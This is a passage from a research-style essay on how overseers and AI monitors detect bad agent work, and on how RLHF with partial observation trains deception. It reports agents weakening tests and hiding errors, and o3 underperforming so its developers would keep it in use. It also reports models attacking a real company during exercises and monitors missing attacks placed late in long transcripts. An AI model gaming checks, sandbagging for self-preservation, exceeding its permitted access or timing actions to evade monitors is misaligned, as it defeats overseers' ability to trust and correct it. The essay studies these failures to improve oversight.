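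An outcome score leaves out the entire process. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a monitor can read the process but also knows whether the result is right. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found that 130 solutions were correct throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

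Eight AI monitors then judged whether each solution contained an error, first without the correct answer and again with it. The second time, they were also warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Knowing the answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of error-free solutions left unflagged.

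Almost all of the extra errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers, where the hit rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the hit rate fell by 8.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. This result is no evidence of improvement, and the sample is too small to establish a decline.

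An ideal observer would expect this split, because a wrong answer reveals an error, but the other 24 faulty solutions have correct answers, as do the 130 sound ones. A rule that flags only solutions with wrong answers would miss all 24 and does not use the reasoning, yet it would get a balanced accuracy of 0.888, which is higher than the monitors' average.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether the monitors relied on the answer they were given instead of checking the argument. They took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that those answers were correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without the answer had found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong. In 98 of those cases, the same monitor passed the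 solution when it had the false answer.

The reverse also happened when monitors were given a false reference answer for a sound solution. They flagged the solution far more often, and 83 percent of the new flags blamed a step within the reasoning. Official answers can also be wrong, as they were for 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely. In record B, "40 of 40" works like a false reference because it indicates that the repair is correct. A reviewer who sees it before reading the code changes might check them less critically, though the experiment didn't test this.

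Physics errors resemble misalignment in that a good result can hide a bad process, but they are a limited substitute for it. None of the models was trying to get an error past a monitor. Only 2 of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. The rest were in side claims, in abandoned or repaired lines of reasoning, or in calculations that didn't affect the result, and a monitor might reasonably ignore those. A weakened test matters much more than those errors, and an agent might also disguise it. The experiment supports the claim that monitors can rely on a known outcome instead of checking the work, but we can't use its hit rates to predict how often monitors would miss sabotage.

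### Successful agents that broke the rules

Agents' scores hide rule-breaking as well as faulty reasoning. In customer-service tests, an agent typically passes if the database ends in the right state, even if it skipped a required confirmation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finds at least one procedural violation in 48. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports violations in about 27 percent of GPT-5's successful runs and 76 to 78 percent of a Mistral model's. These rates combine trivial breaches with serious ones and depend on which rules the researchers check, but they show that runs with the same score can involve very different conduct.

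Agents can also earn a score without doing the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a known shortcut in five cases and finds that the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score. In the most extreme case, a grading fault rewarded an empty submission. The researchers selected cases with known flaws, so these figures don't show how inflated scores usually are.

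Low scores are ambiguous too, because they don't distinguish between an agent that can't do a task, one whose tools failed and one that held back. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations, so a failure may be due to a badly connected tool. It also cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on scientific questions so that its developers would keep it in use.

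### What an average can hide

In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets, now called Anscombe's quartet. Each has 11 points, and all four have almost the same means, variances, correlation and best-fitting line. Their graphs look very different. The first is a loose cloud around the line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a straight line and one lies far above it. In the fourth, ten points share a horizontal position, and a single distant point determines the slope of the line. Someone who sees only the statistics can't tell which data set produced them.

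Similar cases occur in AI reasoning. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) turned models' solutions to logic puzzles into graphs of claims and the links between them. In one example, a model solved the same puzzle twice, once with a focused argument and once with a meandering one that made many unnecessary claims, but both count as correct if only the answer is scored.

Suppose a dashboard averages scores from 500 agent sessions a month, and in a bad month 2 percent of them, or 10, are misaligned. Misaligned sessions score 5 points lower on average, and session scores have a standard deviation of 10. The monthly average falls by 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points, but it also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √500, or about 0.45. Dividing the drop by this chance variation gives a d′ of 0.1 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.22. If 5 percent of normal months trigger false alarms, even an ideal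 observer of the average would detect only about 8 percent of bad months.

Suppose the dashboard instead counts how often an automatic flag fires, which happens in 90 percent of bad sessions and 0.1 percent of good ones.

| What the dashboard shows | Month with no bad sessions | Month with 10 bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, if good sessions average 80 | 80.0, give or take 0.45 | 79.9, give or take 0.45 |
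| Sessions flagged | About 0.5 | About 9.5 |

An overseer who investigates any month with three or more flags would investigate about 1.4 percent of ordinary months and nearly every bad one. The overseer can also use the flags to choose which sessions to open, and about 9 in 10 of the flags would be correct.

The main problem in this example is that a difference of 5 points is small compared with the usual variation in scores. Even an ideal observer with all 500 individual scores, rather than their average, would reach a d′ of only about 0.24. The flag does better because it responds to something specific to bad sessions. If the dashboard averaged the flags, a rise from 0.1 to 1.9 percent would be just as noticeable, but the overseer would no longer know which sessions to open.

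Averaging loses much more information when one session is very bad. If a single session scores 50 points lower, the monthly average again falls by 0.1 and the d′ is again 0.22. But in a list of scores, that session would be five standard deviations below the rest. Chance would produce a score that low in only about one month in 7,000. A dashboard that showed the lowest score beside the average would make the bad session obvious.

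### Incidents that pre-release tests missed

Anthropic tests its models for misalignment before release, but these tests did not reveal behavior as serious as that in the four incidents. This was partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether its setting was real. Since the tests never brought out this behavior, reviewers could not have found it in the results, however those were presented.

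A small drop in the average score may also have hidden a large drop on a few tests. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later simulation of the incidents, it took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It has not published the scores in enough detail to show whether any individual tests fell sharply.

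The incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so its records already contained the evidence. In each exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of information. If the score records only whether the model finds it, a model that attacks a real company and still fails, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, gets the same score as one that follows the rules and fails.

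Anthropic had to search transcripts to find the incidents, and a search of about 141,000 found three of the four. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator that is now investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The review found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others of similar severity. But the scan also limited what Claude reviewed, so Claude would not have seen any misbehavior that left no sign of internet access.

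## Can a shorter view help real readers although it loses information?

Real readers sometimes learn more from a summary than from the full record. A developer with ten minutes to review half a million words of log, for example, may learn more from one well-chosen page. An ideal observer would never do better with the summary, because it can't add information about the record it came from.

### When the shorter view wins

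Rearranging the definition of efficiency gives:

reader's d′² = efficiency × (ideal observer's d′)²

A shorter view therefore helps a reader when:

efficiency on the shorter view × (its ideal d′)² > efficiency on the full record × (its ideal d′)²

In the four-cue version of the payment example, the ideal d′ is 2 for the full record and 1 for a view that keeps one cue. The squares are 4 and 1, so the one-cue view helps only if the overseer's efficiency with it is more than four times their efficiency with the full record. Efficiency can't exceed 100 percent, so an overseer who is already more than 25 percent efficient with the record would do worse with that view. A view that keeps two cues has a squared ideal d′ of 2, so it helps if it more than doubles the overseer's efficiency.

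The table gives invented efficiencies for two overseers, one hurried and one patient, who both flag 16 percent of good repairs.

| View | Ideal d′ | Hurried overseer's efficiency | Bad repairs caught, of 50 | Patient overseer's efficiency | Bad repairs caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, four cues | 2 | 10% | 18 | 50% | 33 |
| Two-cue summary | 1.4 | 50% | 25 | 70% | 29 |
| One-cue summary | 1 | 80% | 23 | 90% | 24 |

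The hurried overseer does best with the two-cue summary, and the patient overseer does best with the full record. Both read the shortest view most efficiently, but neither does best with it.

Each side of the inequality is the square of the reader's d′ on that view. An experimenter can therefore find out which view suits a reader better by measuring hits and false alarms with both, without computing an ideal observer. The ideal d′ is useful for working out how much the reader could still improve.

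A shorter view helps only if the channel selects better lines than the overseer would have chosen, makes them easier to use, or removes material that was getting in the way. Suppose a log has 100 equally informative lines and the overseer has time to read ten, which gives an efficiency of 10 percent. If the channel keeps ten lines at random, efficiency rises to 100 percent, but the squared ideal d′ falls to a tenth of its original value, so the overseer is no better off.

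### AI monitors in long transcripts

Harmless material can hinder AI readers too. One experiment tested three models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as monitors that classify coding agents' transcripts as harmful or harmless. In some of the transcripts, an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. When the researchers put 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before these transcripts, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than without it.

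The researchers also inserted blatant attacks into ordinary sessions, such as a command that sent the user's data to an outside address. No monitor caught all of these attacks in long transcripts. Attacks in the middle were the hardest to find. In the firewall test, one monitor that didn't use extended reasoning caught only 5 percent of attacks when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the original transcript and 100,000 after it. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

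All the evidence of the attack was still in the transcript. An ideal observer might do slightly worse with a longer session, because it contains more innocent steps that could look suspicious by chance. For a blatant attack this effect should be tiny, so nearly all of the drop comes from the monitors. Some of it could be a change in response bias, meaning that the monitors become more reluctant to flag long sessions, rather than a loss of sensitivity. The researchers adjusted the prompts until each monitor flagged fewer than 2 percent of clean transcripts, but they did not measure false alarms precisely enough to distinguish the two.

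Monitors could identify a blatant attack when the researchers cut the transcript off right after it, so the shorter view worked better even though it contained less information. Checking a session repeatedly as it grew also helped, because an attack was then more likely to be recent when a monitor looked. But each additional check could raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of raising one, 50 checks would flag 39 percent of innocent sessions. The true figure would be lower because the transcripts overlap, so the checks are not independent.

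Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped with the blatant attacks, but not with the firewall attacks when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Training GPT-4.1 on synthetic one-line attacks greatly improved its detection of very similar attacks, but produced no statistically significant gain on the firewall test.

This experiment is closer to misalignment than the others in this section because its agents do something dangerous that a monitor is supposed to catch. A misaligned agent could exploit the weakness by waiting until late in a long session to act. The rates may be out of date because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

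A concise trace isn't necessarily easy to follow, either. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning trace and measured how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 traces from 12 models, those from the best-performing models and the models that reasoned most concisely helped the weaker models least. One plausible reason is that these models skip steps a weaker reader needs. A trace's usefulness also predicted how well weak monitors could check mathematical and logical reasoning, but it was a weaker predictor for factual reasoning.

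### Summaries of summaries

Some harmful behavior is visible only across many sessions. A request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test, or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. In 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for such patterns among customers whose AI agents operate a computer. The method has four steps:

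1. A model summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred. The summary follows a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes the types of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
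3. The model assigns the activity to a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. Its instructions also tell it to flag obvious harms that the definitions don't cover. It has flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way.
4. A human reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

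The efficiency gain comes mainly from the second step. Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each total 30 million tokens, far too many for the models of the time to read at once. Replacing each interaction with a 300-token summary cuts the total to 90,000. A monitor that could read only one full interaction at a time could not compare them, so even summaries that lose information could improve its view of the overall pattern.

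Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the original text. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98 percent complete enough. These are good results, but they are averages across the sample. If 10 of every 10,000 interactions were seriously harmful, the 200 without complete enough summaries could include all 10.

Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' verdicts, but reviewers opened the original interactions only if the report looked suspicious. If a harmful user's report looked innocent, the reviewer would probably have judged the user innocent, so this comparison measures false alarms better than misses. The random sample in the fourth step has the same limitation, because reviewers draw it only from users whose reports look suspicious.

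An outside test suggests that the method helps monitors catch more. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents malicious tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall or installing a hidden way into a system. Four AI models acted as monitors and typically caught between 65 and 85 percent of the 52 tasks that required operating the computer, with an average of 77 percent. They almost always did better on requests that an agent could answer in a single response.

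Hierarchical summarization improved monitoring by up to 13 percent. The newer and stronger of the two monitors compared, Claude 4 Sonnet, gained more. Transcript length can't explain much of this improvement, since agents had a default limit of 15 steps and most runs finished within 8 to 10. The summaries may have helped by bringing together actions that looked harmless one at a time.

However, Tian and colleagues report only hit rates. Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 catches 77 percent of malicious tasks and flags 10 percent of harmless ones. With the same sensitivity, it could catch 90 percent by lowering its threshold for flagging, but it would then flag 24 percent of harmless tasks. The reported improvement could therefore reflect a change in sensitivity, response bias or both. Like Anthropic's system, the benchmark concerns people who misuse an agent, and the agents openly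 do what the user asked.

### People judging AI answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of formats for human readers. High-school graduates judged AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for most participants to solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, in one of five formats, with 25 people per format. Participants earned a bonus for correct judgments.

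The study gives acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, which makes it possible to calculate d′.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning summary | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

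Palod and colleagues conclude that full traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't clearly support this. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. This suggests that they were better at telling the two apart and also more inclined to accept answers. They also had a slightly higher d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers, than people who saw both arguments.

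None of these differences is reliable, though. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the d′ gap of 0.41 between the full trace and the answer alone has a standard error of roughly 0.26. The study doesn't support the idea that summaries beat full traces, but it can't rule it out. All five d′ values are low, and an ideal observer could do far better by solving the problems.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them evaluate answers. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent and 67 percent when they found it unhelpful. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries easier to understand and more faithful than raw traces, which they found the most mentally demanding. These ratings may explain why products show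 summaries, but they don't measure whether people detect errors.

In a much larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people used a chatbot to solve ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and then pressed a button to reveal the answer.

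People with summaries solved 6.11 problems on average, and people with answers alone solved 6.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The summaries raised trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in their own answers did not change significantly. It was 81 out of 100 without the summary and 83 with it. The summaries also did not make people's confidence a better guide to which of their answers were right. Both groups thought they had solved about eight problems.

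People with full traces solved only 5.46 problems, but the length of the traces may not be the reason, because the groups also differed in two other ways. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, an open model, while the other groups used GPT-5, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The two models gave equally accurate answers to the chosen problems, but one may have explained them more clearly. Still, some participants, about 10 percent, described the traces as too long or confusing, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down."

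The summaries didn't obviously save time either. The whole session averaged 43 minutes with answers alone and 59 with summaries, though the summary group also had extra questions to answer. Fernandes and colleagues measured how many problems people solved, so the scores don't show whether a format changed how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected good advice.

### People checking agents' work

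An agent's record is harder to check than a single answer because the error can be anywhere in a long series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between. They found it wordy and missed small but important errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the actual one, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, according to the log, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but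 the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three ways of condensing the record: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a short text whose statements were linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants could also open the full record.

People detected 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. They failed to accept 8, 17 and 0 percent of correct answers, respectively. The d′ was about 1 for both the flowchart and the linked text, so people may have caught more errors with the linked text only because they were more willing to object. They did better on both measures with the specification, but spent nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the other two designs. Each design also had its own set of three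 tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the differences.

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible plan but not whether the agent carried out each step properly.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, so participants could click a requirement to highlight the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

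| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, but only because people raised two fewer false alarms. An underlying false-alarm rate as high as 12 percent could still produce none in 24 cases, so the study can't show whether sensitivity or response bias changed. People seemed to find errors faster, though that difference could also be due to chance.

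The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a low confidence rating was a useful sign that someone should check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. There were only 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, so this finding needs a larger test.

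The check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared them by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met also appeared as met in the interface. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This gave them evidence from outside the view and may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

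Two smaller studies found clearer benefits. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about agents' runs, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the new interface, compared with 145 with the older one, and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 80 percent. Part of the gain in accuracy came from one participant who scored 50 percent with the older interface. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with the new one.

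Both interfaces offered the same kinds of information, so an ideal observer should do about equally well with either. Real readers probably did better with one because they could read it more efficiently, as people did when they judged dots instead of columns of figures.

*From Watching to Steering* reports a test in which 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about ten coding runs. They saw half of the runs as an interactive diagram and half as the coding tool's ordinary text log. Accuracy was 95 percent with the diagram and 76 percent with the log, and the average times were 44 and 100 seconds. Because the questions were multiple-choice, a general tendency to accept or reject an agent's work can't explain the gain in accuracy.

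These results show that presentation can make people faster and more accurate when they look for something specific. But the participants knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a developer checking the payment code may not think to ask about the tests. Neither study measured how often people raise false alarms about good work, or how confident they are when they miss a problem.

### Errors that nobody is hiding

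None of these user studies tested misalignment. Palod and colleagues and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied ordinary errors, Fernandes and colleagues studied problem-solving, and the two smaller studies tested whether people could understand a run and find what had gone wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also cautions that people's behavior in its experiment may depend on the type and location of the errors planted in the reasoning traces.

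Errors were also far more common in these studies than they would be in most real work. People using Magentic-UI's old interface caught 13 of 24 bad cases and rejected 2 of 24 good ones. At those rates, the payment team would catch about 27 of its 50 bad repairs a month and wrongly flag about 79 of the 950 good ones, so about three in four flags would be mistaken.

A shorter view can also help with common errors while making rare ones harder to find. Suppose a summary of each repair describes the changes to the payment code clearly but never mentions changes to tests. An overseer might catch many more ordinary bugs with it than with the full record, and the summary would do better in a user study of ordinary bugs. But an overseer using the summary could not see the weakened test in record B, which even a hurried reader of the full record might occasionally notice.

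## What happens when an AI is trained on what the overseer sees?

Overseers with a poor view of an agent's work let bad work through. If developers also train the agent on the overseers' verdicts, what the overseers can see affects how much bad work the agent produces.

A widely used method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs from a model and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

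Suppose a coding agent can fix 80 percent of the bugs it receives. When it gets stuck, it weakens the failing test a quarter of the time and otherwise admits failure. It therefore gets a perfect test score on 85 percent of tasks, including 5 percent where the bug remains. If developers reward perfect scores, training pushes the agent to weaken the test whenever it gets stuck. Perfect scores can then rise to 100 percent while real repairs stay at 80 percent. This quadruples false successes to 20 percent of tasks, but it looks like an improvement to an overseer who sees only the score.

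Two runs that look the same to the overseer get the same approval, so the feedback can't reinforce the honest one over the other. Training reinforces whichever behavior looks good to the overseer more often.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this problem into a mathematical model. An agent's work is a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" or "installation failed". The model has three main parts:

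- The return, G, is the total value of everything that happened.
- The observation function, O, determines what the evaluator sees of each state.
- The belief, B, gives the probability that the evaluator assigns to each possible sequence of states after seeing the observations.

The evaluator can't see the return, so they judge a run by what they expect it to be worth. For a sequence s, this apparent return is:

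G_obs(s) = sum over all sequences s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator usually prefers the run with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so it treats these preferences as judgments of what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a channel that always shows the same states in the same way, RLHF favors the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent return.

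They then define two ways for this to go wrong, deceptive inflation and overjustification. Both definitions use the gap between a run's apparent return and its true return. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return is too high, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it is too low. Each is zero if there is no such gap. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average true return. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

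Their main theorem concerns cases where RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best. The preferred policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

average apparent return − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

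The preferred policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent performance minus its actual performance is larger. This difference equals the overseer's overestimation minus their underestimation, so the overseer must overestimate the preferred policy more or underestimate it less.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how often they occur or how bad they are. Its definition of deception doesn't require intent. A policy can inflate its apparent return simply because the channel hides its bad luck.

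### A failed installation that leaves no message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent also suppresses the error message. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried CUDA and hidden the failure.

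The table compares the agent's options in two settings. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log contains no mention of CUDA.

| Policy | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
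| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the evaluator values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at −2, the average of 1 and −5. This makes a hidden failure look 3 points better than it is, while a visible failure is valued correctly. RLHF therefore trains the AI to suppress errors, which is called deceptive inflation. With these values, logging errors would look better only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 percent.

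More suspicion doesn't always help, however. In the second setting, installing CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But a suspicious evaluator would take the log from stopping there as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt the CUDA installation anyway, with full logging. This is called overjustification, and it lowers the agent's score by 3.5 points.

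Sometimes an evaluator will fail to train the best policy however suspicious they are. In another example, the best policy is to install a package called NumPy quietly, which leaves no message if it succeeds. If the installation has a 50 percent chance of success, an evaluator who thinks a silent log is more than 30 percent likely to mean success trains the agent to skip the installation. A less trusting evaluator trains it to produce a long log that they would rather not read.

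The model's assumptions fit some channels better than others. Truncated transcripts and test scores follow fixed rules, as the theorem requires, but a model-written summary of the same record can vary. Lang and colleagues also leave out cases where an agent directly influences what the evaluator sees, as in a self-report, so their model probably understates the problems with such reports. It also assumes that evaluators calculate expected returns over complete sequences of events, which real evaluators don't do. Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model, but real training uses limited data and stops before it finds the best-looking policy, which could weaken the effects.

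### Can an overseer discount a flattering view?

An overseer who knows that an agent hides failures can trust its clean logs less. Lang and colleagues prove that this removes the problem completely if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment and the channel behave. The average apparent return then equals the average true return for every policy. In the first CUDA setting, such an evaluator would know that an agent that suppresses errors has failed whenever its log doesn't mention CUDA. The evaluator would therefore value suppressing errors at 3 points, less than the 3.5 for logging them.

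Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. An evaluator who knew this much could give correct feedback without looking at the log. The evaluator's knowledge would also have to stay current as training changes the agent's behavior. Once the agent logs its errors, hidden failures stop happening, and an evaluator who hasn't seen one for months may become less suspicious. If their suspicion falls below 83 percent, hiding errors becomes the agent's better strategy again.

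Discounting the final message also corrects the overseer's estimate only on average. RLHF usually compares individual runs, so if an honest and a dishonest repair end with the same message, trusting that message less lowers the reward for both equally. To favor honest repairs, overseers would have to judge whole policies or see something that differs between the runs.

### When feedback reveals the true objective

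Developers could instead correct the learning algorithm. Given what evaluators saw and believed, the algorithm can search for objectives that would have led to their choices. Lang and colleagues work out how much of the evaluators' actual objective this method can recover.

When evaluators see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. When they see only part of each run, a further uncertainty can remain, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. It consists of all changes to the return that can result from changing the rewards for individual states and that average to zero, given the evaluator's beliefs about what happened, for every possible view. The evaluator would make the same choices with or without such a change, so more feedback can't rule it out.

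In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and is worth 11 points either way. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, their feedback shows only that the average value is 11. The feedback would be the same if success were worth 0 points without suppression and 22 with it, and an agent trained on those values would learn to suppress errors.

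The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity. A silent log could mean either a quiet success or no attempt, but the algorithm can learn the value of no attempt from other logs. It can then work out the value of a quiet success from how the evaluator rates silent logs.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings, while an algorithm that modeled the evaluator's view found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was still ambiguous. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity. But nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible record of a coding agent's work.

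When the evaluator's only disadvantage is a limited view, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model on what the evaluator saw instead of on the full record. A reward model trained on the full record may attribute the evaluator's approval to events the evaluator didn't know about.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking evaluators for feedback after they have experienced the outcome and are less uncertain. A developer who approves the payment code today might reject it after a month of customer complaints. Delayed feedback helps only if the harm becomes visible and someone traces it to the repair.

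### Does more feedback help?

Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, derives a limit on what any learner can achieve when feedback doesn't reveal which of two rules it should follow. Let D be the share of cases where the rules disagree, and TV the total variation distance between the full sets of feedback that the two rules would produce. The learner's error rate under at least one of the rules is then at least:

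(D ÷ 2) × (1 − TV)

Any answer to a disputed case is wrong under one of the two rules. If the feedback would be the same under both rules, TV is zero and the minimum error is D ÷ 2, no matter how much feedback the learner receives.

For the coding agent, the rules might be "reward real repairs" and "reward perfect scores". An overseer who sees only scores gives the same feedback under both. The rules disagree on 5 percent of tasks before training and 20 percent after, so the minimum rises from 2.5 percent to 10 percent. The formula assumes a fixed mix of cases, but training changes that mix and can make cases where the rules disagree more common.

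Anahtarci's main application is to vague instructions. For example, an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe may not specify whether sarcasm counts as toxic. In a test on 100 comments, a small Qwen model gave both labels a probability of at least 20 percent for 29 comments. After allowing for sampling error, Anahtarci calculated a minimum error rate of 8.4 percent. A reworded prompt and two control tasks with exact rules each gave a minimum of zero. But the reworded prompt made the model put nearly all its probability on one label, so its minimum of zero doesn't show that the instruction was clear. Anahtarci cautions that the result concerns this model and prompt, not what people find ambiguous.

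The permanent minimum applies to human oversight only if the channel removes every difference between the rules. If the feedback differs even slightly between the rules, the total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 as independent feedback accumulates, and the minimum falls toward zero. An overseer creates such a difference by occasionally opening the full record or asking the developer what the rule means.

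Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that feedback is limited even when it is informative. A person has to turn what they value into a judgment and then express it, and both steps can transmit only so much information. Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, each requiring a different response, and the feedback carries C bits. The error rate is then at least:

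1 − (C + 1) ÷ log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the minimum is 50 percent. Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't lower it.

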